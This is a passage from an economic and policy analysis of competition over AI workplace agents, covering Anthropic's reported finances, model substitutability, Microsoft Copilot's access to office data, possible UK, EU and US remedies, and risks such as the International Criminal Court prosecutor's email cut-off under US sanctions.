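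Still, Glean's recurring revenue doubled in the nine months before December 2025, a period that included Slack's restrictions on outside search companies. The restrictions evidently didn't stop Glean from growing, although it might have grown faster without them. The Autorité also sees an opening for firms like Glean because, in professional use, access to a customer's internal data could replace the expensive data from the web and news publishers that general-purpose agents need.

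### Where Anthropic's money goes

Anthropic is the best test of the four-way comparison, because it has a frontier model and no established suite, and it filed accounts in October before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports these results:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
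| Growth on the previous quarter | About 144% | About 47% |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15% leaves out pay in shares and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Pay in shares is a real cost to investors, so the adjusted margin overstates how profitable the business is. The size of the donation charges was a one-off, so the reported loss makes the underlying business look worse than it is. Anthropic's adjusted profit was about $2.5 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also calculates from the filing that the company's cash flow was positive in the first half of the year, at $3.9 billion.

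These results contradict the strong form of the surface thesis, in which a firm without a suite can't earn much from agents. They also fit the model thesis poorly. Anthropic blames the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. It has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. So far, Anthropic's profit has gone to computing power, one of the complementary assets that Azoulay and colleagues list, and not to access to mailboxes.

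But surface owners can take the gains without charging Anthropic, by selling their own agent to customers who would otherwise have bought Claude. Anthropic's accounts don't show these lost sales.

A bigger difficulty is that much of Anthropic's work doesn't need an office suite. The Autorité describes the company as known mainly for Claude Code, its coding agent. MediaPost reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of its revenue comes from tokens rather than subscriptions. Coding agents typically use many tokens. Ramp's data are consistent with this. The median business that pays for AI spends $15.70 per employee per month, while the top 1% spend $9,568, which is more than most companies could spend on office tasks such as renewing contracts.

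Anthropic's success may therefore show only that a good model can earn a lot where no surface owner blocks its access. That success would still matter for office work, because a company that earns $17 billion in a quarter, much of it probably from programmers, could afford to train its next model even if Microsoft shut it out of Outlook.

Agents are also expensive to run. The Autorité cites an estimate by the accounting firm EY that a chatbot's answer cost 4 cents in 2023, and that an agent organising a complex task would cost $1.20 on average in 2026. Since April, Anthropic has charged business subscribers for usage as well as for each licence. Under the old flat fee, an employee who handed Claude 100 such tasks a month could have cost Anthropic $120. Usage charges bring in more revenue as customers give Claude more work, but they also make a rival's cheap or free assistant more tempting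 for everyday jobs.

### How replaceable are the models?

*Open-weight* models have weights that anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, and that the best American one was about six months behind. If a free model is only three months behind the leaders, a surface owner should be able to replace any model maker that asks too much.

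Businesses mostly don't behave as if that were true. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Kharazian found that 3.6% of all businesses on Ramp used open models. He thought the true share was lower because the services he counted also sell access to closed models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that demand for cheap Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

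One explanation is that a small lead in accuracy on each part of a job becomes a large lead on the whole job. In the seven-part contract renewal, for example, lowering a model's accuracy on each part from 95% to 90% reduces its chance of getting the whole job right from about 70% to 48%. An employer that pays a sales manager to fix the failures may save money by using the better model, even if it costs several times as much. Some employers also refuse to use Chinese models, or would rather not run a model themselves.

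Customers pay for a better model only while it stays ahead. More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). A model maker that fell a year behind would have little left to sell. A mailbox, by contrast, becomes more valuable with every year of messages in it.

Anthropic has also had to cut prices. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is roughly 3% of what its revenue would otherwise have been, far less than one would expect to lose in a price war between identical models.

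Businesses can easily switch between the two leading makers, or use both. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian (2026) called the cost of switching between their models minimal, though the passage was about OpenAI's coding agent. In January, 16% of businesses on Ramp paid both companies, twice the share a year earlier. In September, 43.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 55.9% paid any AI supplier, so at least 28.5% must have paid both, which is more than half of the businesses that paid for AI.

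Kharazian offered two explanations for the overlap in January. Companies might want different models for different teams, or they might be trying out a second supplier before choosing one. The continued rise favours the first explanation, though nine months may be too short for companies to finish a trial. Either way, a business that already pays both makers can move its next job from one to the other without a new contract, which keeps either maker from charging much more than the other.

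### Microsoft as a customer of its rivals

Microsoft began offering Anthropic's models in Copilot in September 2025, although it already had a long-term licence to OpenAI's. It now also has models of its own, and Nadella calls all of these models substitutable.

If that were entirely true, Microsoft would have had little reason to add Anthropic's Claude except to gain bargaining power with OpenAI. But Microsoft may also have added Claude because it did some office tasks better than anything Microsoft had. In that case, even the owner of the leading office suite couldn't make a competitive agent from the models it already controlled.

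Users presumably choose a model themselves for the 10% of Copilot queries that the automatic setting doesn't handle, and their choices would help tell these explanations apart. If they picked Claude far more often than the automatic setting does, Microsoft would be saving money by giving up some quality. The price Microsoft pays Anthropic would be better evidence. If it stayed high after Microsoft improved its own models, that would suggest Claude remained hard to replace.

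Microsoft also depends on the models it buys from OpenAI and Anthropic for part of Copilot's quality. If Anthropic raised its prices, Microsoft could send requests to other models within hours, but it would lose whatever made Claude worth adding. Both companies in turn depend on Microsoft for access to mailboxes and, in part, for computing power.

### When a model maker refuses to sell

Model makers can shut out rivals too. In June 2025, with only a few days' notice, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a coding product, had to its models. Press reports at the time said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. A business that had built its process around Claude in Windsurf was in much the same position as one that relied on Glean to search Slack.

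Anthropic has limited access for safety reasons as well. In April 2026 it gave its Mythos model only to selected companies and organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to the Autorité, the model was considered too good at finding exploitable computer vulnerabilities. Even a limit set for safety gives the chosen organisations an advantage over those left out. But Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale two months later, with added safeguards, which suggests that it wasn't trying to keep the capability for itself.

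Refusing to supply a surface owner would be a bigger step, and at present it would probably lose money. Suppose that, after computing costs, Anthropic earns $2 a month from each Copilot user whose requests go to Claude and $10 from each subscriber to its own agent. It would gain from cutting off Microsoft only if more than one in five of those users bought a Claude subscription. Few would, as long as Copilot could fall back on OpenAI's models. Refusal could become profitable if Claude were so far ahead that Copilot became noticeably worse without it.

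A refusal by a model maker also has a shorter effect than one by a surface owner. A customer that loses access to the best model can use the second best, and a model as good as the one it lost will probably be on sale within a few months. If a surface owner blocks access to the customer's own email from last week, no other company can supply it.

### Model makers start building workplace software

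Anthropic has begun to build its own workplace software. According to the research firm Sacra, Claude Docs and Slides let users edit documents and presentations inside a conversation and then share or export them. In September 2026 Anthropic began to merge Claude Cowork with its ordinary chat product, so users can schedule recurring work and check on it from any device. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell business subscriptions with shared workspaces.

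In the renewal example, Claude could now draft the contract, let the finance director edit it and store the finished version, without anyone opening Word. The agent handling next year's renewal would then find this year's contract in Claude. Anthropic holds more of the work context as such documents accumulate there.

Carlton and Waldman's theory gives Microsoft reason to fear this development, in which a seller of a complement later offers a substitute, but it is at an early stage. The customer's request still arrives by email, the customer's lawyers still use Word, and Sacra notes that Claude also connects to Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. An employer would also have to move its mail, calendar and sign-in system before it could cancel its Microsoft subscription.

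Model makers would have less reason to spend money on document editors if they expected access through connectors to stay cheap and good. Their investment may therefore be a sign that they take the surface thesis seriously, or they may simply want users to see results without leaving the conversation, which is reason enough. If they succeed, the same companies will own both the model and the surface, as Google does, and the small number of such companies will matter more than which thesis is right.

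### Muse and Dots

Meta's personal agent, Muse, competes with OpenAI's Dots, agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Both launched around September 2026. Meta has no major office suite, but it can offer Muse to the billions of people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. That fast uptake fits the view that distribution matters as much as the model. OpenAI first offered Dots only to subscribers on its more expensive plans. On 2 December, it opened them to people who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

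The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distribution, though, because OpenAI has plenty of it. ChatGPT has more than a billion monthly users, but OpenAI chose to offer Dots only to those who pay, possibly because a busy agent costs far more to run than a chat. The number of accounts is also a weak measure of use, since it includes anyone who set up Muse in September and never returned. To learn what Meta's distribution is worth, one would want to know how many people still use each agent after three months and how much each user brings in after computing costs.

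Software owners can still keep both agents out of their products. Amazon blocked Muse despite Meta's size. The sales manager could set up Muse or a Dot in a few minutes, but couldn't connect it to the company's Outlook account if the administrator had blocked outside agents.

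## What competition authorities are doing, and which remedies could work

Employers can bargain with a surface owner and rivals can try to work around it, but only a public authority or a court can order the owner to open its software. Britain's competition authority is closer to having that power than any other authority looking at office software.

### The UK investigation of Microsoft

A 2024 UK law lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set rules for a very large technology company without proving that the company did anything wrong. The CMA must first find that the company has strategic market status in a particular digital activity. It opened its investigation of Microsoft on 14 May 2026, proposed on 16 October to give Microsoft this status, and must decide by 13 February 2027.

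Parts of the legal test are easy to meet. The activity must have a link to the UK, and the company's turnover must exceed £1 billion there or £25 billion worldwide. The argument is about two other conditions, which the CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) explains. Microsoft must have "substantial and entrenched market power" and a "position of strategic significance". It has such a position if at least one of these is true:

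- it is very large in the activity
- many other firms use the activity to run their own business
- it could extend its power into other activities
- it can strongly influence how other firms behave

More than 20 million people in the UK rely on Microsoft's software at work, so strategic significance should be easy to show. Entrenchment is harder to show, because the CMA has to look at least five years ahead, to early 2032. Microsoft argued that such a forecast can't rely on assumptions from before the AI era. An anonymous provider of AI services expected AI to make Microsoft's software more important, because agents need the context stored in it. Agents may well improve enormously by 2032 and still need to read email threads, so the forecast should depend on whether they will still need Microsoft's permission to do so.

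The proposed designation covers office software, PC operating systems, server operating systems, databases and security software. When it opened the case, the CMA suggested treating all five as one activity because organisations combine them to create a work environment for their staff. The contract renewal uses at least two of them, since Outlook and Teams are office software and Entra ID is security software. Microsoft objects that each product has its own rivals, pointing out that Linux runs more than two thirds of customers' processor cores even in Microsoft's own cloud. Collabora Productivity, which sells an office suite based on LibreOffice, thinks Microsoft's power in office software is overwhelming and warned the CMA against grouping the markets if that would dilute the evidence of that power.

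How the case treats Copilot also depends on definitions. ITIF argues that Microsoft can't have substantial power in AI assistants, because Copilot competes with Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. That is a good argument against designating Copilot as a separate product, but it doesn't address the complaint that Microsoft uses its power over Outlook and Teams to help Copilot. The CMA's description of office software includes both Copilot's features inside Word and Outlook and the assistant in the Copilot app. The anonymous AI company wants the description to cover any Microsoft AI that reads work data, even if it has no user interface. Otherwise, rules written for features in apps like Outlook might not cover an agent that handles renewals overnight.

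### What the CMA might require

Designation would not by itself change what Microsoft does. The CMA published a roadmap with its October proposal. According to EconoTimes, the roadmap names cloud licensing, interoperability, AI features in office software, communication tools and security software as areas for possible further work. Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* (2026) adds that the CMA will look at bundling and at making it easier for developers to connect their products. The CMA's *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets* calls the roadmap "indicative", so the CMA has committed to gathering evidence but not to any particular rule.

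In May, the CMA was more specific about what rules might do, and all of its examples would help a rival to Copilot. Rules could prevent Microsoft from giving its own products better API access than rivals get. They could let customers choose another supplier "without any commercial penalty", including when Microsoft adds a new tool to an existing package. They could also change setup screens and prompts that steer users towards Microsoft's products.

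The CMA's main instrument is a *conduct requirement*, which it can impose to prevent future harm. It must first consult the public and show that the rule is effective and proportionate. The rule must also serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A *pro-competition intervention* is more far-reaching, but the CMA would first need to investigate again and find that competition had suffered. The CMA can also decide not to act if Microsoft offers voluntary changes that would work sooner.

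The CMA published the responses to its proposal on 2 December. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft opposed designation and called the proposed scope too broad, while Google and the Open Cloud Coalition supported designation. The coalition cited an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that Microsoft's licensing practices cost the UK public sector about £60 million a year. That is roughly 3% of the £1.9 billion that the public sector spent on Microsoft licences in 2024/25.

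Both supporters were mainly concerned with what Microsoft charges customers who run its software on other companies' clouds. The CMA finished a long investigation in July 2025 and found that these charges harmed competition, so a rule on cloud licensing could come before rules about agents, which would have much less evidence behind them. The anonymous enterprise software provider had urged the CMA in June to look beyond cloud services when considering how Microsoft extends its power.

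### The French opinion

France's Autorité de la concurrence found that AI agents are easier to launch than to grow. Subsidised computing for newcomers would therefore address the smaller problem, launching an agent. The recommendations in the authority's July 2026 opinion, on interoperability, data portability and common standards, are aimed at the larger problem of growth. Standards will do the least by themselves, because they don't oblige software owners to grant access.

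The opinion is advisory, so it creates no duties for Microsoft or anyone else, and it doesn't find that any company broke the law. It can still lead to enforcement. For example, the Autorité's 2023 inquiry into cloud computing led to a raid on a company in the graphics card business.

### Does the Digital Markets Act reach agents?

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) also sets rules in advance for very large companies, which it calls gatekeepers. But it applies only to a fixed list of services, and office suites aren't on the list. Operating systems are, and the European Commission designated Microsoft a gatekeeper for Windows in September 2023. The list also covers messaging services, including email. Microsoft's consumer mail service, Outlook.com, and Gmail were both large enough to qualify, but the Commission accepted Microsoft's and Google's arguments that neither was an important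 gateway between businesses and their customers.

An agent might also come under the law as a "virtual assistant", another category on its list. The definition covers software that handles tasks or questions and gives access to other services in response, which fits an agent that finds an email and sends a contract. The duties, however, would fall on the agent's owner. If the Commission designated ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to let other services work with it, but Microsoft could still keep ChatGPT out of users' mailboxes.

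The Windows designation is more useful to outside agents. Microsoft has to give other companies free access to the same Windows features that its own services use. The developer of an agent that operates the screen on the sales manager's computer could therefore ask for the same access to Windows that Copilot has. The email thread, however, is on Microsoft's servers, and an agent reaches it through Graph, which isn't part of Windows. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must apply the same access duty to rival AI services on Android phones.

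The Commission's action over WhatsApp also suggests that the DMA has a gap. WhatsApp is a designated service, but the DMA's requirement that it connect with other services covers only messaging services. The Commission had to use ordinary competition law to get AI assistants readmitted.

The DMA required the Commission to review the law by May 2026 and to consider whether the list of services should change. Adding office suites would require an amendment accepted by both the European Parliament and the member states' governments. German law may offer a quicker route. In September 2024 Germany's competition authority designated Microsoft as a whole, not just Windows, and the authority can now prohibit certain practices anywhere in the company's business. The anonymous provider of AI services cautions that both laws predate today's agents and don't deal effectively with the agents' need for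 data, identity and permissions.

### United States

The United States has no comparable law, so federal authorities usually have to win a case or reach a settlement to make a company change its conduct. In February 2026, Bloomberg News reported that the Federal Trade Commission was asking Microsoft's competitors about Microsoft's licensing terms and its bundling of AI and security software with Windows and Office. The FTC's questions overlap with the CMA's, but an inquiry does not require Microsoft to change anything.

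The most relevant US remedy so far concerns Google. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he barred it from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini app. He included Gemini to keep Google from using the same methods in AI as it had in search. The ban applies to Google's deals with other companies, such as phone makers, so Google can still put Gemini into Gmail.

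A US case about access to mailboxes would be difficult, because courts there rarely make a company deal with a rival. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court placed an earlier ruling that held a ski company liable "at or near the outer boundary" of the law. That company had ended a joint ticket with a smaller competitor, an arrangement it had chosen freely and that had apparently made money. By that reasoning, Microsoft would run a greater risk by closing Graph, which it has offered for years, than by withholding a new service from the start.

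### Equal access

An equal-access rule would require Microsoft to let an outside agent read and do whatever Copilot can, provided the employer approves. A regulator could list everything Copilot can access and order Microsoft to give other agents access to each item. It could also require Microsoft to build Copilot entirely on interfaces open to everyone, as the anonymous AI company proposed. Copilot would then have to find the finance director's message through the public API. If that API were slow or incomplete, Copilot would work less well too, so Microsoft would have a reason to fix it.

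Microsoft has told the CMA that outside AI products already use the same APIs as it does. If so, the rule would require Microsoft to change very little.

Britain has used this approach in telecoms. In 2005 BT, which owned most of the country's phone lines, agreed to supply many products to rival providers on the same terms as its own retail business received, including price, timescale and ordering system. The European Commission has made a similar suggestion to Apple. In a passage that the anonymous AI company quotes, the Commission called Apple's own use of the public route an "efficient, automatic way" to ensure that other companies' products work properly.

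Price needs a separate rule, and the regulator could use the earlier test of whether Copilot would still break even if it paid the same fee. Disputes over such fees can last years. In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to give rivals the information they needed to connect their server software to Windows. In 2008 it fined the company €899 million for charging too much for that information, and a court later reduced the fine to €860 million. Under UK law, if Microsoft broke a duty to offer fair payment terms and other measures failed, the CMA could ask each side for a final offer and choose one.

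Independent engineers could check compliance by examining which interfaces Copilot's code uses. They could also send the same thousand requests through Copilot and an outside agent, and compare the delays and missing results. These checks have to continue for years because software changes. A 2002 US settlement required Microsoft to disclose the Windows interfaces that its own browser and media player used. Three technical experts monitored compliance, and parts of the settlement lasted until 2011.

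Microsoft would probably object mainly on security grounds, since Microsoft (2026) found gaps in how outside products handle protected files. A shared API could close some of these gaps by applying the employer's policies to every agent. Microsoft couldn't control what Anthropic did with a file after receiving it, so the rule should let Microsoft set published conditions on things like storage and deletion. An agent's maker should also be able to appeal to someone outside Microsoft if Microsoft refuses it access, because Microsoft sells Copilot and its own employees judge the agent's security.

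The rule might also delay new features, because a public API takes more work than a private one. Apple has withheld some features from users in the EU and blamed the DMA's interoperability rules. A regulator could limit the delay by letting Microsoft test a new Copilot feature with a small number of customers for a few months before it has to publish the interface.

### Separate sale and pricing

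Competition authorities could require Microsoft to sell each suite with and without its assistant, at different prices. Experience in the EU suggests that the price difference is essential. In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft charged the same for both versions, and hardly anyone bought the one without the player. The Teams commitments, by contrast, require a lower price for a suite without Teams.

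One rule would require Microsoft to reduce the price for customers who leave out the assistant by at least what the assistant costs to provide. In the earlier example, paid Copilot adds $15 a month to the package price. If Copilot costs Microsoft $12 a month per user, the package complies. If it costs $18, Microsoft has to raise the difference to at least $18. A rival that charges $20 would still be more expensive than Copilot at either $15 or $18. The rule would prevent Microsoft from selling Copilot at a loss inside a package, but it wouldn't guarantee a rival any customers.

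Large customers seldom pay list prices, so Microsoft could show the required price difference on its list and then cancel it with a discount for customers that take Copilot. The regulator would need to see a sample of actual invoices, as well as Microsoft's computing costs.

This kind of remedy often arrives too late. The commitments that ended the Teams case came more than six years after the conduct at issue began. The UK system can be faster. The CMA designated Google in search in October 2025 and imposed its first three conduct requirements eight months later, in June 2026. At that pace, the first rules for Microsoft would arrive around October 2027, but they could take longer. The CMA also designated Apple's and Google's mobile platforms in October 2025, and a year later it was still opening a consultation on one possible rule for Apple.

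The law lets the CMA prepare rules while it is still deciding on designation, and the Coalition for Fair Software Licensing urged it to give those rules priority. Existing contracts could delay the benefits of a rule. An employer that signs a three-year agreement in early 2027 couldn't benefit from a rule made that autumn until 2030, unless the rule let it drop Copilot mid-contract, as the Teams commitments let customers drop Teams.

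### Neutral defaults

A rule on defaults would cover the Copilot button in Outlook and the prompts that encourage people to press it. It might require Microsoft to let an employer put any approved agent in the same place. The administrator could choose one agent during setup or let employees choose among several. This should be easier than offering a choice on home computers, because administrators already compare products as part of their job.

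The best-known precedent shows how enforcement can fail. In 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission it would show Windows users in Europe a screen offering a choice of web browsers. Between May 2011 and July 2012 the screen was missing from an updated version of Windows, and about 15 million people never saw it. The Commission, which had relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance, fined it €561 million. Anyone could have found the fault by setting up a new computer. A regulator could run a similar test on Outlook after every major update, comparing how many clicks it takes to reach Copilot with how many it takes to reach a rival.

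Such rules are hard to design, as the CMA is already finding. Its first three requirements for Google's search engine did not settle the question of user choice, and it consulted on revised proposals in September 2026.

Giving administrators a choice of agents could also help companies that are already large. Most administrators would recognise ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on a list and might not consider anything else. Google (2026) supported the investigation of Microsoft in June. Google has a frontier model and sells the main rival to Microsoft 365, and designating Microsoft would not oblige Google to open Gmail to anyone.

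How much the large model makers would gain depends on how close their products are in value. Suppose, as before, that the best agent is worth 100 a year to an employer and the next best 80, but both come from outside companies with free access to the suite. The leading maker can charge at most 20 above its costs, and the employer keeps at least 80. If the second agent is worth only 30, the leading maker can charge up to 70. Opening the suite therefore mostly benefits employers if several good agents compete for their business, but a model maker that is far ahead could take much of what Microsoft loses.

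Smaller companies would have a better chance if administrators could add agents not on the list, Microsoft published its technical requirements, and it charged no large fixed fee. The regulator could count how many agents from outside the biggest firms gain customers this way each year. If almost none did, the French concern about expansion would also apply to the remedy.

### Data portability

A portability rule would let an employer export its data from Microsoft 365 in a form other software can use. A single download wouldn't be enough for an agent, because new messages arrive every day. Open banking is a better model. In 2017 the CMA ordered nine large banks to let customers share their account data with other companies through standard APIs. Those companies can keep fetching new data as long as the customer consents, and they can also start payments.

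Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services, including cloud-based office software, a right to move their data to another supplier. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may no longer charge for the switch. These rules help an employer that wants to leave Microsoft, but do less for one that wants to keep Outlook and use Claude with it.

File formats matter as well as access. Collabora Productivity asked the CMA to name document formats and APIs in the designation, because Microsoft controls how its programs implement the format that most offices use.

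A regulator could test data portability with a fictional company. The regulator's staff would fill Microsoft 365 with a year of the company's messages, contracts and permissions, export everything to a rival suite, and have the same AI agent handle 100 contract renewals in each. They would then trace every additional error in the rival suite to see whether the export had left something out or the rival had imported it badly.

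Microsoft could object that a broad rule, requiring it to give competitors everything in Work IQ for free, would reduce its earnings from the product and so its reason to invest. The rule could instead cover only what the employer and its staff have supplied, such as messages, files, permissions and corrections to an agent's work. A rival could build its own index from that material. An agent's notes are a borderline case. When Copilot records that a customer wants every contract in two languages, Microsoft's software produces the note, but the fact comes from the employer's email. Such notes should be exportable, because Microsoft can hand them over at little expense and employers would find it harder to change agents without them.

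Equal access raises the same concern about investment, but there Microsoft could charge a fair fee each time an outside agent used the index.

### The contract renewal under each remedy

Suppose the sales manager's employer wants to use Claude for renewals and the CMA adopts only one of these rules.

| Rule | What changes | What still gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access | Claude can find the discount limit in Teams and send the contract wherever Copilot could | Copilot is already in the package and has the button in Outlook |
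| Separate sale | The employer can spend the money it saves on Claude | Claude may still miss the discount limit |
| Neutral defaults | The button beside the email thread opens Claude | Claude may lack the context to do the job well |
| Portability | Claude can work from a copy that stays up to date | Claude needs other permission to send the contract or book a meeting |

Equal access is the most useful remedy for this job. An agent that offers the customer 10% when the limit is 5% isn't worth having, however cheap it is and wherever its button appears. Everyday tasks such as rewording an email need little context, so for those a rival that is only slightly better than Copilot Chat might gain more from separate pricing and a place in Outlook than from equal access.

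None of these rules would open customer records held in Salesforce to outside AI agents, because the proposed UK designation covers only Microsoft. A law that covered every business software vendor would solve this, but it would also burden small vendors whose customers can easily leave. A regulator could reasonably start with Microsoft and then see whether Salesforce's terms become the main obstacle to access.

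Microsoft has opened one important route without being ordered to. It announced that it would drop the Copilot licence requirement for Work IQ less than three weeks after the CMA began its investigation. Microsoft may have planned this long before, since it earns money from the access. But it can withdraw the access or raise the price once the CMA has lost interest. The least intrusive rule would therefore require Microsoft to keep the access it now offers, and to give a good reason and long notice before making it worse. This would require no new engineering, and developers could build on Work IQ with less fear of losing access.

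## Power over organisations, governments and the public

Competition rules deal mainly with prices and with rivals' access to customers. But a company that controls how agents reach workplace data can also see an organisation's work, influence what agents recommend and cut off service. An employer is exposed to these powers even if it pays a fair price for access.

### Seeing an organisation's work

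Microsoft has stored other companies' email for years, but an agent collects related material from several software suppliers. After the contract renewal, Anthropic's servers may hold a more complete record of the negotiation than either Microsoft's or Salesforce's.

A supplier could use such information to improve its own products. An employer could use it against staff, for example by asking an agent who had complained about a pay cut, which once meant reading thousands of messages. Governments can also demand it. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, US authorities with a valid legal order can make an American company hand over data it controls, even if the data is in Europe. In June 2025 a senior Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee this would never happen to French citizens' data, though he said it never had.

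Contracts and data protection law limit what suppliers may do, and the large model makers promise not to train on business customers' data by default. But a court can override some such promises. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers, so the business contract gave better protection than the consumer one.

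Encryption gives stronger protection, but it limits what agents can do. Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president in the UK, telling British MPs that customers can add their own encryption to what they store in the cloud. If only the employer has the key, Microsoft can't read an encrypted contract, but neither can Copilot or any other agent that runs on a supplier's servers. An employer could encrypt its merger plans and leave routine renewals readable. Competition does little to stop suppliers from snooping, because customers won't switch to a rival over something they never discover.

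### Steering what agents recommend

Suppose the sales manager asks an agent to choose an electronic signature service for the new contract. Two services are equally good, but one pays the agent's maker a commission, so the maker could make the agent favour it. A surface owner could similarly influence an outside agent by changing the surface's search results or tool descriptions. The employer might then overpay, and the other service would lose sales without knowing why. The same methods could influence the public when people ask agents about news or politics.

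A small bias in an agent's recommendations is hard for one customer to notice. Across many slightly different requests, a neutral agent might recommend each of two services half the time. If its maker raised one service's share to 60%, an employer that asked five times a year would see nothing odd. An auditor who made 200 such requests would have about an 80% chance of detecting the bias with a standard statistical test. Audits are harder when agents adapt to each user, because an auditor posing as a fictional company may get different advice from a real one.

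Employers can compare the advice of two agents, and many already pay for both Claude and ChatGPT. Comparing is worth the effort for a large purchase but not for every hotel booking. The law can also punish steering, though slowly. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service above rivals' in search results. It had opened the investigation in 2010, and the EU's highest court did not settle the case until 2024.

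### Cutting off a prosecutor's email

The best-known cut-off involved ordinary email. In 2024 the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity, issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and a former defence minister. The United States, which is not a member of the court, sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, under an executive order of 6 February 2025.

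In *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, De Martin (2025) quotes an Associated Press report from May 2025. Court staff told the news agency that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. British banks had also blocked his accounts.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft said it was in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". The two accounts could both be true, since Microsoft could have kept serving the court while one official lost his mailbox. Microsoft did not say in the statement who disconnected him.

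In February 2026 Milward told the MPs that it had been the court's decision, and that the court can switch its own users on and off. Microsoft then apologised to Parliament for an "inaccuracy" in this evidence, according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, which summarises The Register's reporting. That leaves little support for the claim that the court made the choice. It matters more that Microsoft could not lawfully have kept Khan's account open without the US government's permission, because the US order forbids American companies to provide services to a person on the sanctions list.

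Governments that use the same software face the same risk. In June 2025, a member of the British Parliament asked what the case meant for the government's use of Microsoft products. The government replied that it would be inappropriate to comment because Microsoft had denied the report (Parallel Parliament, *Microsoft*, 2025). But British departments were equally exposed whether or not the report was true.

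### What the court and European governments changed

By September 2026 the International Criminal Court (ICC) had replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source office suite from Germany. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) takes this from a Financial Times interview with the deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, who called the court's preparations for more US sanctions a "buffer". The court had also paid staff months in advance and made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance. A Russian newspaper article, Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026), reports instead that Microsoft ended the relationship because of sanctions. The interview is better evidence, because Khan works at the court.

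Choosing a European supplier did not fully protect the court. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, dropped the court as a customer for fear of US sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). European companies often need American banks, customers or software, so the threat of US sanctions can influence them too.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court and gave American companies six months to wind down their business with it (Quell, 2026, *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*). The same day, however, the US Treasury issued a licence exempting certain transactions involving "Telecommunications and Enterprise Software" (reproduced in Mr. Sanctions, 2026, *October 9, 2026*). According to a Russian state news agency relaying a Dutch newspaper, American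 IT companies may keep supplying and maintaining such software, and the licence has no end date (Sputnik, 2026, *媒體：國際刑事法院儘管遭受制裁仍能繼續與美國IT公司合作*).

Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026), a later Finnish news report, says the sanctions blocked the court from using Microsoft's office tools, which is hard to reconcile with that licence. But the US government can withdraw a licence at any time, so an organisation in the court's position that had stayed with Microsoft would keep its email only as long as the government allowed.

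European governments have three kinds of response:

- **Law.** The EU's "blocking statute" can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option" but discussed its rapid use with the European Commission. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the Commission to activate it before the temporary US licence expires. It would put a company like ProcoliX in a difficult position, since obeying either side could mean punishment by the other.
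- **Diplomacy.** Germany, France, Italy, the UK and four other countries jointly objected to the October sanctions.
- **Other software.** Switzerland's government is testing openDesk as a replacement for Microsoft's products, according to Kobie (2026), in *Switzerland edges away from Microsoft with OpenDesk trial*. Denmark's digital ministry announced a move to LibreOffice within weeks of the first report about Khan's email, though its government was also in a dispute with the United States over Greenland.

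Most governments still depend on American technology companies. Vili Lehdonvirta, a professor of technology policy at Aalto University, told the Finnish news agency STT that about two thirds of Finland's public digital services run on American clouds. He also said some German municipalities had decided to leave Microsoft but reversed the decision because leaving proved too difficult.

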